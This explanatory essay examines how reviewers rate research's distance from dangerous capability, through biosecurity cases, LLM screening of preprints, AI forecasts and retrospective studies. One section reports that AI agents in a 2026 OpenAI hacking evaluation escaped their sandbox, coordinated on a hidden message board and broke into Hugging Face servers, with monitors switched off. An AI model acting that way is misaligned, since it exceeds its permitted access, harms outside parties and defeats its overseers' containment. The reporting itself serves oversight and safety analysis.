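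A deliberately broad first list makes sense if someone then checks it quickly and the projects continue in the meantime. But NIH suspended the work first, and more than a year later it still seemed to be waiting for the guidance and the review board. It is unclear whether NIH has reinstated any of the awards. Handling false alarms this way does a lot of harm when the disease being studied kills more than a million people a year.

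The episode shows how much a rating can change when officials alter the question by a few words, even when the definition stays the same. It is not a clean test of agreement, because the leadership knew what the staff had decided and could overrule them. NIH's statement also omits the length of both lists, so outsiders can't calculate a kappa.

Reviewers could easily differ because the definition of gain-of-function (GOF) research is disputed. In an article published by ASBMB, a society of biochemists, the philosopher Nicholas Evans said of such research that "no one agrees on what it is". Senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, formerly the government's leading infectious-disease official, had reached opposite conclusions about the same experiments. Some researchers count only work that makes a pathogen more virulent or transmissible in humans. By that standard, the virologist Stanley Perlman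 told the society, "no GOF experiments have been performed".

### A language model reads preprints

Language models could apply one set of instructions to thousands of projects, which no committee has time to do. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, tried this on bioRxiv, a website where biologists post papers before peer review. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They collected the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025.
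2. They searched these for the names of dangerous agents, for technical terms and for terms from US policy, which left 2,361 preprints, or 4.5 per cent.
3. They took the 1,000 most recent of these and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 score each one from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, three times over, with the criteria in a different order each time.
4. They flagged every preprint whose average score on any criterion was 3 or more.

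Nine of the criteria describe worrying outcomes, such as resistance to treatment or the ability to infect new species. Three concern pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The researchers devised the other five themselves, to measure how much usable detail a text contains about producing, modifying or obtaining a dangerous agent.

The model flagged 232 of the 1,000 preprints. It flagged 142 on the pandemic criteria, 114 on the outcome criteria and 53 for detail, with 13 in all three groups. The most common outcome was a change in the range of species a pathogen can infect, at 3.5 per cent. The 23 per cent flagged applies only to preprints that had already matched a keyword. If the older matches resembled the recent ones, the model would have flagged about 550 preprints in all, or 1 per cent of the two years' output. A human reviewer could cover that many by checking about five a week.

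To test the method, Sharma and colleagues also scored 500 bioRxiv preprints that had matched no keyword and 500 random preprints from arXiv, a site mostly for physics, mathematics and computer science. The average scores were 0.020 and 0.001, against 1.162 for the preprints that had matched. So the model can distinguish a paper about a dangerous virus from one about algebra, which is very easy. A committee would need to know whether it can distinguish a dangerous virus paper from a harmless one. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they have not checked the scores against human judgements on a large scale.

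Their instructions also make the model likely to give high scores. They tell it to count indirect evidence and include a worked example, a study that compared how H5N1 flu strains from people, cattle and a mountain lion spread among hamsters. The example gives the study 3 out of 5 for deliberately enhancing a pathogen, enough to flag a preprint, on the grounds that comparing the strains implies a potential for adaptation. A model that follows this example will score consistently, but it will also tend to flag preprints that only measure naturally occurring pathogens.

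Titles and abstracts leave out most of what a reviewer needs for a distance rating. A reviewer can seldom learn from them the full methods, whether the supplementary files contain sequences or code, or how hard the work would be to repeat. They also can't show what an abuser would still have to do, or which laboratory skills and legal controls stand in the way. Sharma and colleagues say they mapped the availability of information and did not measure anyone's ability to cause harm. In one of their examples, the model flagged a study of how a bat coronavirus infects human cells, which they describe as a legitimate public health project.

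The keyword search can also miss hazardous papers, such as one that describes a general method for redesigning viruses without naming any listed organism. Even if all 500 unmatched bioRxiv preprints had been harmless, the sample could not have ruled out a hazard rate of 0.6 per cent, or about 300 of the 50,000 papers that the search excluded.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that biosafety committees use such tools to decide which submissions experts should read first. This seems sensible, as long as nobody treats a low score as clearance. If the model wrongly flags a project, an expert spends an hour reviewing it, and the laboratory doesn't lose its grant.

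### How steady the scores are

Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score each preprint three times and measured how consistent its scores were using Krippendorff's alpha. An alpha of 0.80 is usually required for firm conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones. GPT-4.1 reached about 0.67 on eight of the 17 criteria and 0.80 on none.

It was fairly consistent about whether a pathogen could cause a pandemic (alpha 0.78) and least consistent about whether a text revealed a way to make or obtain a dangerous agent (0.33). An open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, showed the same pattern, with alphas of 0.84 and 0.31. This is a problem for distance ratings, which depend much more on usable detail than on which organism is named. The low alphas may be partly statistical, since few abstracts contain such detail and alpha, like kappa, tends to fall when nearly every answer is the same. The researchers also blame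 their definitions, which nobody has yet validated.

The two models differed far more from each other. Averaged across all the criteria, GPT-4.1 scored the keyword-matched preprints 1.16 and gpt-oss scored them 0.19. A funder who used the same cut-off for both would get very different lists, and couldn't tell which was better from how consistent each model was with itself.

Studies of AI judges in other fields suggest that ratings can depend even more on the evidence than on the judge. In *AgentStripes*, Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) had language models rate how well engineered 30 publicly available AI agents were. The models rated 40 features of each agent from 0 to 3, and fixed rules turned these ratings into a level from 0 to 7. When the models judged the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same, but only 11 of 22 stayed the same when the researchers changed which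 evidence the models saw.

Agreement on 11 out of 22 may be no better than chance. In the main results, 17 agents were at level 1, one was at level 2, and the judges had not seen enough files to decide on the other 12. Two sets of random ratings in those proportions would match about 48 per cent of the time. This suggests that a committee could improve agreement more by standardising the application packet than by choosing a better model. People also respond to changes in the evidence. In 2012, US advisers reversed their position on the H5N1 papers after seeing revised versions.

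Breaking a judgement into smaller questions may also help. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), a language model graded research plans against ten requirements written for each research goal. For each requirement, it had to list which of seven general guidelines the plan violated, such as the one against vague proposals. The researchers found in early experiments that this produced better-grounded scores than asking the model directly for a number. Before giving an overall rating, a reviewer of dual-use research could similarly ask whether each component of the dangerous capability already exists and whether the project would supply it.

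Machine-learning experts approved 84 per cent of the requirements that another model had extracted from published papers. That is encouraging, but people who approve the same requirements can still disagree about whether a plan meets them. The grader's requirements also came from a paper in which the work had already succeeded, an advantage that no reviewer of a new proposal has.

### Consistent and wrong

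Disagreement between reviewers sets a minimum for their error rate. If two reviewers disagree on 40 per cent of yes-or-no questions that have a right answer, one of them is wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 20 per cent. High agreement doesn't guarantee a low error rate, because both reviewers can make the same mistake.

Suppose each of three reviewers misses a certain kind of hazard one time in five. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it only 0.2³ = 0.8 per cent of the time. If the reviewers are three runs of one model that always gives the same answer, they will always agree, and all three will miss the hazard 20 per cent of the time. A committee that replaced five disagreeing experts with a consistent model would therefore get a higher kappa but might miss more hazards.

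Human reviewers can share errors too, especially if they trained in the same field or rely on the same list of pathogens. All 18 experts in the iGEM study came from the United States, Canada or Europe. Disagreement within a panel is useful when reviewers know different things, and a chair who pushes for a single number too early may lose that knowledge.

In software engineering, researchers can sometimes check an AI judge's verdict against real outcomes. Naik and colleagues cite work in which language models' verdicts on whether code was correct agreed only weakly with test results. They also cite a study of ten labelling tasks in which agreement among models predicted agreement with humans, so consistency between different models is worth measuring as a first check. But nobody can run a research proposal like a program, and the nearest equivalent is to see what approved projects went on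 to produce.

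## Cases in which results later tested the rating

Reviewers rarely learn whether a rating was right, but occasionally a project produces a result people can compare with the original judgement. In the mousepox, Wuhan and OpenAI cases below, the work produced something the people responsible had thought unlikely. With H5N1 flu and GPT-2, reviewers already knew what the researchers had made and had to predict what others would do with it. In the drug-discovery case, the developers deliberately tried to find out how far their own model was from misuse.

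### Mousepox, 2001

Two researchers in Canberra, Ron Jackson and Ian Ramshaw, wanted to control mice, a serious pest in Australia, with a contraceptive vaccine carried by a modified mousepox virus. Hardly any vocabulary for rating such a project existed at the time. *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2015) traces the phrase "dual use dilemma" to a 2004 report. A reviewer would probably have rated the project as distant from any weapon, since mousepox does not infect people and the aim was to prevent births among mice.

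According to Evans, the modified mousepox virus killed all the mice without immunity, all the vaccinated mice and 60 per cent of those with genetic resistance. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* describes the worry that the same change might let smallpox escape its vaccine.

The forecast of the result was wrong, but a "distant" rating would still have been partly right. Anyone who wanted to misuse the finding would still have needed smallpox virus, which officially exists in only two laboratories. The experiment removed one step by showing that such a change could defeat a vaccine, but the hardest step, obtaining the virus, remained. A rating based on the number of remaining steps would therefore have placed the project closer to a weapon, while one based on access to materials would hardly have changed.

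The researchers published only after much discussion. The Australian government judged publication safer, largely because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what could happen. This is a reasonable argument for publishing a warning, but a weaker one for publishing the full method, since a warning can be much shorter.

Scientists still disagree about whether the result should have been a surprise. The Australian immunologists Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs replied in the same year with *Creation of killer poxvirus could have been predicted*, which cited earlier work on how such viruses interact with the immune system. If they were right, the project needed a reviewer with different expertise more than a stricter rule. Nobody knows whether a human poxvirus would behave the same way, and the experiment that would settle the question should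 not be run.

### H5N1 flu in ferrets, 2011–12

In the early 2000s about 60 per cent of people known to have caught H5N1 bird flu died, according to the Congressional Research Service, but there were no confirmed cases of one person infecting another. Some virologists doubted that the virus could ever spread easily among mammals. Two NIH-funded teams, one led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, found that altered versions could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people.

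The US government's biosecurity advisory board therefore already had results when it gave its opinion. In December 2011, it recommended that journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let somebody repeat the experiments. In March 2012, after reading revised manuscripts, it voted unanimously for full publication of the Wisconsin paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of the Rotterdam one. Both appeared in full within months.

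The board had more information about the viruses in March than in December, although the viruses themselves were the same. The revised Rotterdam manuscript made it clearer that the ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died of it, and the board learned more about how health officials might use the findings to spot dangerous changes in wild viruses. The December judgement of severity therefore rested partly on an incomplete description, which the board could have discovered by questioning the authors further. Its judgement that the papers would make the work easier to repeat was sound, and the revision did not affect it.

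No known attack has used either paper, but this is weaker evidence for the March decision than it looks. If publication had created a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year, the chance of getting through the 14 years to 2026 without one would still be 0.99¹⁴, or about 87 per cent. At 5 per cent a year, it would be about 49 per cent. The absence of known attacks can be evidence against a very large risk, but it doesn't show whether the risk is small or zero.

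The benefits are hard to check too. H5N1 was still not known to spread easily between people when the Congressional Research Service updated its briefing in March 2025, so no human pandemic has tested whether the papers give useful warning.

Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, complained afterwards that the March meeting had been arranged in a way that favoured publication. Even with the better information in the revised text, a third of the voting members had opposed publishing the Rotterdam paper.

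Imperiale and Casadevall thought the dual-use label had failed to identify clearly which research needed extra scrutiny. They also noticed that the debate had moved from biosecurity (deliberate misuse) to biosafety (accidents). A board reviewing publication can do little about an accident, because the laboratory already has the virus. In October 2014, after a series of unrelated accidents at government laboratories, the White House announced a pause on new funding for certain work with influenza, MERS and SARS viruses. NIH's infectious-disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects and contracts it thought the pause covered.

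### The EcoHealth grant and the Wuhan laboratory

A project that was not stopped became much better known. In May 2014, NIH awarded a five-year grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit in New York, to study which bat coronaviruses might threaten people. Some of the work took place at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, where researchers made hybrid viruses by combining the outer spike protein of one bat coronavirus with the rest of another.

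The pause applied to projects that reviewers could reasonably expect to make the listed viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible among them, by the respiratory route. In May 2016, officials read a progress report and asked EcoHealth whether the pause covered its work. EcoHealth answered that its planned MERS-like viruses were "highly unlikely" to have any potential to cause disease, and offered to stop if any of them grew beyond set limits. In July, the officials decided that the pause did not apply. HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023) describes this sequence but does not assess whether the scientific decision was right.

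The campaign group U.S. Right to Know obtained emails from that review. In *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, it reports that the reviewers relied largely on EcoHealth's own assurances, and that one of them described the SARS-like part of the work as "technically not covered". The group also reports that the Wuhan laboratory built two of the hybrids in September 2015, before anyone at NIH asked about them.

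The officials did attach a condition that EcoHealth stop all experiments with any hybrid that showed "enhanced virus growth greater than 1 log over the parental backbone strain" and send in the data. One log is a factor of ten, so the limit was ten times the growth of the virus the hybrid was based on. This was sensible because the reviewers couldn't be sure of their forecast, and the condition set in advance a numerical result that would show it to be wrong.

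The condition weakened over time. HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025), which explained why the health department was barring EcoHealth from federal funding, records that NIH left the condition out of the May 2017 award notice by mistake. It returned in June 2018 with different wording. If a virus exceeded the limit, work no longer had to stop automatically, but EcoHealth had to "notify" NIH immediately and further research "may require review". The new wording also compared viruses with "wild type strains" instead of the parental strain.

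In the same year, NIH checked the project against the health department's new framework for pandemic pathogens and again found that it fell outside the definition. NIH (2021) later said this was because these bat coronaviruses had not been shown to infect people.

During the grant's fifth year, mice infected with one of the hybrids became sicker than mice infected with the original virus. NIH described this as an unexpected result that the researchers had not set out to achieve. Its staff also concluded that the hybrid had probably exceeded the growth limit. They reached that conclusion only in 2021 because EcoHealth did not submit the report, due in September 2019, until 3 August 2021. The HHS Office of Inspector General found no evidence that NIH had asked for it before July 2021, although department rules required a reminder within 30 days of the deadline.

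The forecast that the hybrids would be no more harmful had therefore failed, at least in these mice. The safeguard was meant for this situation, but it depended on the grantee to measure the growth, recognise that it mattered and report it. The condition named the officials to notify, but the inspector general found no evidence that NIH had clearly defined the process or the timeline for notifying them "immediately". The limit also applied only to growth, so a hybrid that grew five times as well as its parent and killed far more mice would not have triggered it.

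One part of the original judgement has held up better. NIH says the viruses studied under the grant were genetically much too distant from SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, to have become it. Democrats on the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic reported that they had seen no evidence that the grant's work led to that virus. The pandemic's origin is unresolved, but the failure of the growth limit matters whatever the origin was.

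EcoHealth disputes that it broke the condition. It says the figure in its fifth-year report came from an experiment it had already reported in April 2018. NIH staff compared the two reports and thought the experiments were probably different. The laboratory's notebooks could have shown whether they were, and NIH requested them in November 2021 and again in January 2022. EcoHealth did not have them, and its agreement with the Wuhan institute did not guarantee access to them. According to HHS, NIH had still not received them by October 2024. Even if EcoHealth is right about the experiment, the inspector general agreed with NIH that a figure in an annual report does not count as immediate notification.

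The other argument is about whether the pause should have covered the work from the start. Kim (2021), in *What's going on with EcoHealth Alliance, the NIH and coronavirus research?*, found that scientists disagreed about whether the mouse experiment was high-risk gain-of-function research. Defenders point out that the original virus could already infect human cells, so a hybrid that could do the same had not gained that ability. Becerra (2022), then the US health secretary, added that a virus that attaches to a human receptor in a laboratory study or an animal may not be able to infect people. Both points are fair, but they concern only humans, while the pause covered harm to mammals.

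The officials in 2016 had to judge what was reasonably anticipated, and an unexpected result doesn't prove that they judged badly. But their procedure under the later framework told staff to "err on the side of inclusion" when deciding whether to refer a project for further review. The inspector general recommended that NIH check whether staff were following that procedure.

### A drug-discovery model turned to toxic molecules, 2022

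Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, had an AI model that proposed new drug molecules and avoided any it predicted would be toxic. Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos and two colleagues wrote in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) that the company's scientists had spent years on such software without seriously considering its misuse. No committee had rated the software. The scientists began to think about misuse only when a Swiss government laboratory invited the company to speak at a conference on new technology and weapons.

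"Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery" (2022) describes an exercise in which researchers had a drug-discovery model look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000 that met the researchers' threshold. Some were known nerve agents, and others were new molecules that the model predicted would be even more toxic. The researchers made none of them.

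The company had in effect rated its software by its purpose, and that rating failed. The model had always been close to the end capability if distance means the modification a result would need, but it was much farther away if distance means the skill and materials needed. A person with a list of molecules would still have to obtain ingredients that governments control, make one of the molecules, and avoid being poisoned in the process. Many of the new molecules might also have proved unstable, impossible to make, or less poisonous than the model predicted.

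How much the model would add to the danger is disputable. States have made chemical weapons for over a century, and a shortage of known poisons doesn't hold back anyone who wants one. But a new molecule might not appear on the lists that customs officers and chemical suppliers check. The exercise can't settle the question, because it measured how easily the model could produce candidates, not whether anyone could use them.

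The trial's most useful feature may be how little time and equipment it required. The developers learned something important about their own project in an afternoon, on a computer they already owned. A reviewer of similar software could reasonably ask for such a trial before giving a rating, as long as the team first agreed on who would see the output and where to keep it.

### GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 is the best-known candidate for a false alarm in AI. In February 2019 the company feared that people would use the language model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam, so it released only a version about one-twelfth the size of the full model. It released larger versions in May and August.

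By November OpenAI had better evidence. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people how credible they found text from each version of GPT-2. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, and the next largest, which was already public, scored 6.72. The full model's marginal contribution, beyond what anybody could already download, would therefore be very small. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse and published the full model.

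The prediction that GPT-2 would be widely misused looks wrong. The period after November 2019, when the full version became available to anyone, is the better test, because a lack of misuse before then might have shown that the caution was working. Investigators could not trace any wave of machine-written deception to the full version, but such text is hard to trace, so some misuse could have gone unnoticed.

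OpenAI was less wrong about language models in general. Fraudsters and propagandists began using them once better ones were available, and OpenAI has since published reports on state-linked groups that used its products. Whether an alarm raised a few years early counts as false depends on which end capability the rating was about, and OpenAI's 2019 announcement did not distinguish this model from later ones.

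Critics at the time accused the company of seeking publicity and of making it harder for other researchers to check its work. The delay did hinder those researchers, but only modestly, and OpenAI could reverse it, which makes it easier to justify at a low probability of harm than an outright ban would be. It was also useful only briefly, because in August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University released their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. A rating that relies on withholding something has to include an estimate of how soon somebody else will make it.

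### OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluation, July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI's public summary gives no danger rating for the test itself, but the company's rules and the test conditions show what it assumed.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and its later governance framework both focused mainly on the public release of models. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reached the "High" level needed safeguards before deployment. Only the higher "Critical" level also required safeguards during development, whether or not the company planned a release. The later framework's risk process covered externally deployed models, and internal use only in some cases. The model mainly responsible for the break-in was for internal research and had never been released.

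OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that staff had "tested and validated" the sandbox, the isolated set of computers in which the agents worked. They did not apply the protections that customers' versions of OpenAI's models have, and the monitors that read a model's written reasoning were not running. In practice, staff treated the test as safe on the grounds that the agents could not get out of the sandbox.

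An internal team at OpenAI had already seen agents reaching the internet without permission in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June a security alert led responders to an improvised message board that the agents were using, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July the security team closed one route and rebuilt the affected service, but the people in charge of that response did not know how significant the message board was. Within days of evaluations resuming, the agents were on the internet again, and they went on to run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. An alert from OpenAI's monitoring led staff to the activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced an intrusion.

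The failed judgement was about containment, and it was circular, because staff relied on the sandbox to hold a model whose ability to break out of sandboxes they wanted to measure. They kept to that judgement through three warnings, in May, June and early July. A first rating can be wrong for lack of information, but by July that was largely no longer an excuse, although the information was spread among teams that had not put it together.

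Some of the danger was visible in the test's design. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up on a task, even one that looked impossible, and some tried increasingly risky workarounds. A reviewer might have asked beforehand what a persistent agent would do with a problem it could not solve, though that is easier to say now than it would have been in June.

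OpenAI's confidence in the safeguards it had left off seems better justified. In later tests, using the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The company also says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That lead time probably overstates the monitors' ability somewhat, because the company had improved them using lessons from this incident.

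OpenAI's documents differ slightly on how clear the warnings were. The technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, according to Axios, while the company's summary says they "should have". Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also broke into real systems during tests, so OpenAI was not the only company with misplaced confidence. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the EU's duty to report serious incidents may not cover OpenAI's research model, because the company never put it on the market.

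OpenAI has since reversed the burden of proof for its most severe alerts, so responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this rule had applied in June and the system had graded the alert as severe, the on-call staff would have had to show that it was false to let the evaluation continue. OpenAI has also said it will review how it identifies higher-risk evaluations when outside laboratories test its models.

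### What a remembered case can prove

One case is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen. After the mousepox case, a committee could no longer assume that a project on a harmless-looking animal virus would have a harmless result. A well-documented case can also show where a procedure failed, as the inspector general's audit shows for the growth limit. But the six cases give almost no information about how often reviewers are wrong, because nobody knows how many comparable projects there were.

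Suppose a funder rated 10,000 projects, and four that it called distant from a dangerous capability became notorious when they proved to be near one. The public would hear about the same four whether 400 of the projects were near or only five. The funder would have missed 1 per cent of the hazards in the first case, which is an excellent record, and 80 per cent in the second.

The cases also became public in ways that most projects do not. The mousepox and drug-discovery teams chose to publish their surprising results, which a less candid team would not have done. Hugging Face detected a break-in. NIH asked for EcoHealth's missing report only after the pandemic had made the Wuhan laboratory famous, and without that attention the result might still be in an unfinished draft. Other grants with similar conditions may have produced similar results that nobody followed up.

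Correct "distant" ratings leave even less evidence. If a committee approves a study of a plant virus and the team publishes a modest paper on it, no journalist or congressional investigator has reason to examine the committee's decision. Anyone who judged reviewers by the famous cases would therefore conclude that they nearly always underestimate danger, whether or not they do.

If a funder stops a project, nobody finds out what it would have produced, so a wise refusal and a foolish one look the same afterwards. Nobody can learn whether the tuberculosis studies that NIH suspended in 2025 were dangerous while they remain suspended. GPT-2 can be called a false alarm only because OpenAI eventually released it. If the company had withheld the model and nobody had copied it, its supporters could still claim that they had prevented a flood of propaganda, and its critics could not prove them wrong.

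## Large-scale checks: applications traced back to research, and forecasts set against outcomes

A fair test of distance ratings would follow a large batch of rated projects, including obscure ones, until it was clear how close each had been to a dangerous capability. That would show how often reviewers are wrong, which famous cases can't show. The large studies that come closest to this test had other purposes, and none began with a reviewer's rating. Defense officials and science funders traced finished technologies back to the research behind them, economists followed papers and grants forward to patents, and forecasters of AI progress have scored their own predictions. These results test common assumptions among reviewers, such as that basic research is a long way from any use, but they don't give an error rate for reviewers.

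### Weapons traced back to 1945

In the 1960s the US Defense Department wanted to know whether its research spending had produced better weapons. *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) describes how teams of specialists examined 20 weapon systems and major pieces of equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a torpedo, naval mines and a cargo aircraft. For each one, they looked for science and technology that its predecessor had not used and traced it back to "events", each a new idea and the work that first tested it. A team had about three months per system, and together the teams documented 710 events.

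In *Project Hindsight*, an earlier summary of the work, Sherwin and Isenson (1967) found that only 10 per cent of the innovations in the newer weapons had existed when engineers designed the older ones, 10 to 20 years before. Nearly 95 per cent of the events grew out of a recognised defence need. They traced only 0.3 per cent to undirected science, research done to extend knowledge rather than to solve an assigned problem. That would be about two of the 710 events in the final count.

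Time lags varied widely within basic science, which weakens the support these figures seem to give a reviewer who treats "basic" as another word for "distant". Basic research aimed at an assigned problem entered weapon development about nine years after somebody had the idea, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. A reviewer who knew only that a project was basic science could therefore misjudge the lag by more than a decade.

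Even knowing a project's specific application was not enough to predict that engineers would use the result. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering thought it might matter more whether the scientist knew which engineers needed the work, and whether those engineers knew who was doing it. A reviewer can check this fairly easily by asking who is waiting for the result and whether they are in touch with the team.

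Hindsight also includes something close to a checked distance rating. Work on the Bullpup and Lance missiles and the C-141 cargo aircraft began after an assurance that the necessary science and technology was in hand, but the dates of the events show that it wasn't. For Lance, about 41 per cent of the events came after development had started. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering explains that engineers judge a proposed weapon from experience or by extrapolating from it, and must extrapolate further for more advanced weapons. In these cases they extrapolated too optimistically and rated the weapons as nearer than they were.

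The three projects went ahead anyway, and the missing research was done along the way. The mistake was about how much work remained, so a rating of "near" might still have been right about the outcome. Nobody can calculate from these 20 weapons how often such assurances fail, because a weapon that engineers abandoned for lack of the missing science would not have been among them.

### A longer look-back

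Hindsight covered only research done after the Second World War. If engineers began designing a missile in 1957, the study could include at most 12 years of earlier research. Comparing the missile with a predecessor also excluded older science, such as Newton's laws, because both missiles depended on it.

*Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), a study that the Illinois Institute of Technology carried out for the National Science Foundation, set no limit on how far back it traced research. The researchers chose five civilian innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memories) and matrix isolation (a way of studying short-lived molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas). They followed some of the research back to the 1850s. The history of ferrites runs from work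 on crystal chemistry in 1895 to the first commercial use in computers in the early 1950s.

About 70 per cent of the events in TRACES were "non-mission" research, which scientists did for the sake of knowledge without special regard to its use. This research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation, around or before the start of the period that Hindsight covered.

A rough calculation shows how much the result depends on how far back a study looks. By 20 years before the innovation, 70 per cent of the non-mission events had already happened, compared with 38 per cent of the events in research aimed at an application. Out of 100 events, 70 would be non-mission, and a study covering only the last 20 years would count 21 of them. It would count between 19 and 30 of the other 30, depending on how many were late development work. The non-mission share would fall from 70 per cent to between 41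 and 53 per cent.

That is a big drop, but it still leaves the figure far above 0.3 per cent, so most of the gap must have other causes. Missiles and electron microscopes draw on different kinds of research. The TRACES teams also had less detailed rules for classifying events than the Hindsight teams, so the two might have labelled the same event differently. Each study's findings also suited its sponsor. The Defense Department learned that research aimed at weapons produces useful results, and the National Science Foundation, which funds a great deal of undirected research, learned that such research eventually does too.

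The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Sherwin and Isenson said they were not questioning the value of undirected science over 50 years or more. A committee that cares only about the next ten years can reasonably treat most undirected research as distant. For mirror life, which may be decades away, the committee would need to look back over the longer period, and the same research would no longer seem safely distant.

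Neither study can show how likely a project is to lead to an application, because both start from successful applications and leave out the projects that produced none.

### Counting citations to a patent

Ahmadpoor and Jones (2017) developed a measure similar to a distance rating. In *The dual frontier*, they linked 4.8 million US patents with 32 million research papers and counted the fewest citations separating each paper from a patent.

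If a patent cites paper A, A cites B, B cites C, and C cites D, then A is at distance 1 from a patent, B at 2, C at 3 and D at 4. If another inventor later files a patent that cites C directly, C moves from 3 to 1 and D from 4 to 2, while A and B stay where they are. C and D are now closer to an application, even though the work in them hasn't changed.

About 80 per cent of the papers that other researchers had cited led to a patent through a chain of this kind, and the linked papers were typically two to four steps away. Since most research is connected to technology, knowing that a particular line of research is connected would be of little use to a reviewer. The number of steps is more informative, although a count of steps leaves out time and difficulty.

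A bigger drawback for reviewers is that the measure works only in retrospect, because a new proposal has no papers for anyone to cite. A committee could start its rating from how far earlier papers in the same field were from patents, but that distance would not reflect what makes this proposal different.

### Grants followed forward

Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017), in *The applied value of public investments in biomedical research*, avoided the problem of starting from successes by taking 365,380 grants, nearly all that the US National Institutes of Health funded between 1980 and 2007, and looking for later patents. Only 8.4 per cent of the grants had produced a patent that directly acknowledged the funding, but 31 per cent had produced a paper that a private company's patent later cited.

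The researchers then tested whether basic grants led to patents less often than applied ones. Because nobody agrees on what "basic" means, they tried four definitions:

- whether the grant's abstract mentioned a disease
- whether it concerned people
- whether the funder had asked for research on that topic or the scientist had proposed it
- how complex an organism the team studied, from viruses up to humans, among grants that were not about a disease

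Under the first definition, 35 per cent of the disease grants had a paper cited by a patent, compared with 30 per cent of the others. The other definitions made hardly any difference. Even work on simple organisms that was not aimed at a disease was almost as likely to be linked to a patent as work on more complex organisms.

On those percentages, a reviewer who relied on the label would have done little better than chance. About half the grants mentioned a disease, so the two groups can be treated as equal in size. If the reviewer had rated 1,000 disease grants as near to a patent and 1,000 others as distant, 350 of the first group and 300 of the second would have turned out to have a link. The reviewer would have missed 300 of the 650 linked grants, or 46 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for a coin toss.

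The label may be a little more informative about timing. Li and colleagues also found that patents on approved drugs cited papers from about 5 per cent of the grants. Grants that did not mention a disease seemed to take longer to be linked to these patents, but ended up linked to a similar number. A funder that checked after ten years might therefore conclude that basic research was harmless or useless, then change its mind after 25.

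### Why a patent is a poor stand-in for a weapon

Companies patent inventions to make money from them and keep competitors away. Somebody planning an attack has no reason to file a patent, and a government weapons programme may keep its results secret. An experiment that made a virus spread more easily might have no commercial value, in which case few patents would cite it, however dangerous it was. Hundreds of patents might cite a better way of making insulin, which would not help an attacker.

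Citations are imperfect evidence. Li and colleagues point out that applicants cite papers to satisfy legal requirements and may cite more than they used. Citation counts also leave out the training of people. If a grant trains a student who later invents something, there may be no citation linking the invention to the grant. This is a serious omission for dangerous research, because attackers often lack practical skill.

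The rates certainly don't carry over. Nearly a third of the grants were linked to a patent, but nobody thinks a third of medical research leads to a weapon. The label's failure is more likely to carry over, though that is still an inference from patents to weapons. EU guidance generally exempts work at the two lowest readiness levels from export control. This exemption depends on early research being far from use, and the grant data give that assumption little support. Hindsight did cover real weapons, but they were large systems that took a government years to build, so they are a poor model for a danger that could begin with a single culture dish.

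### Forecasts of AI progress

Many distance ratings are time estimates, such as "at least a decade away". AI is a good field for checking them because results arrive quickly enough to score a forecast within months. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own, with what happened.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
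|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
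| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

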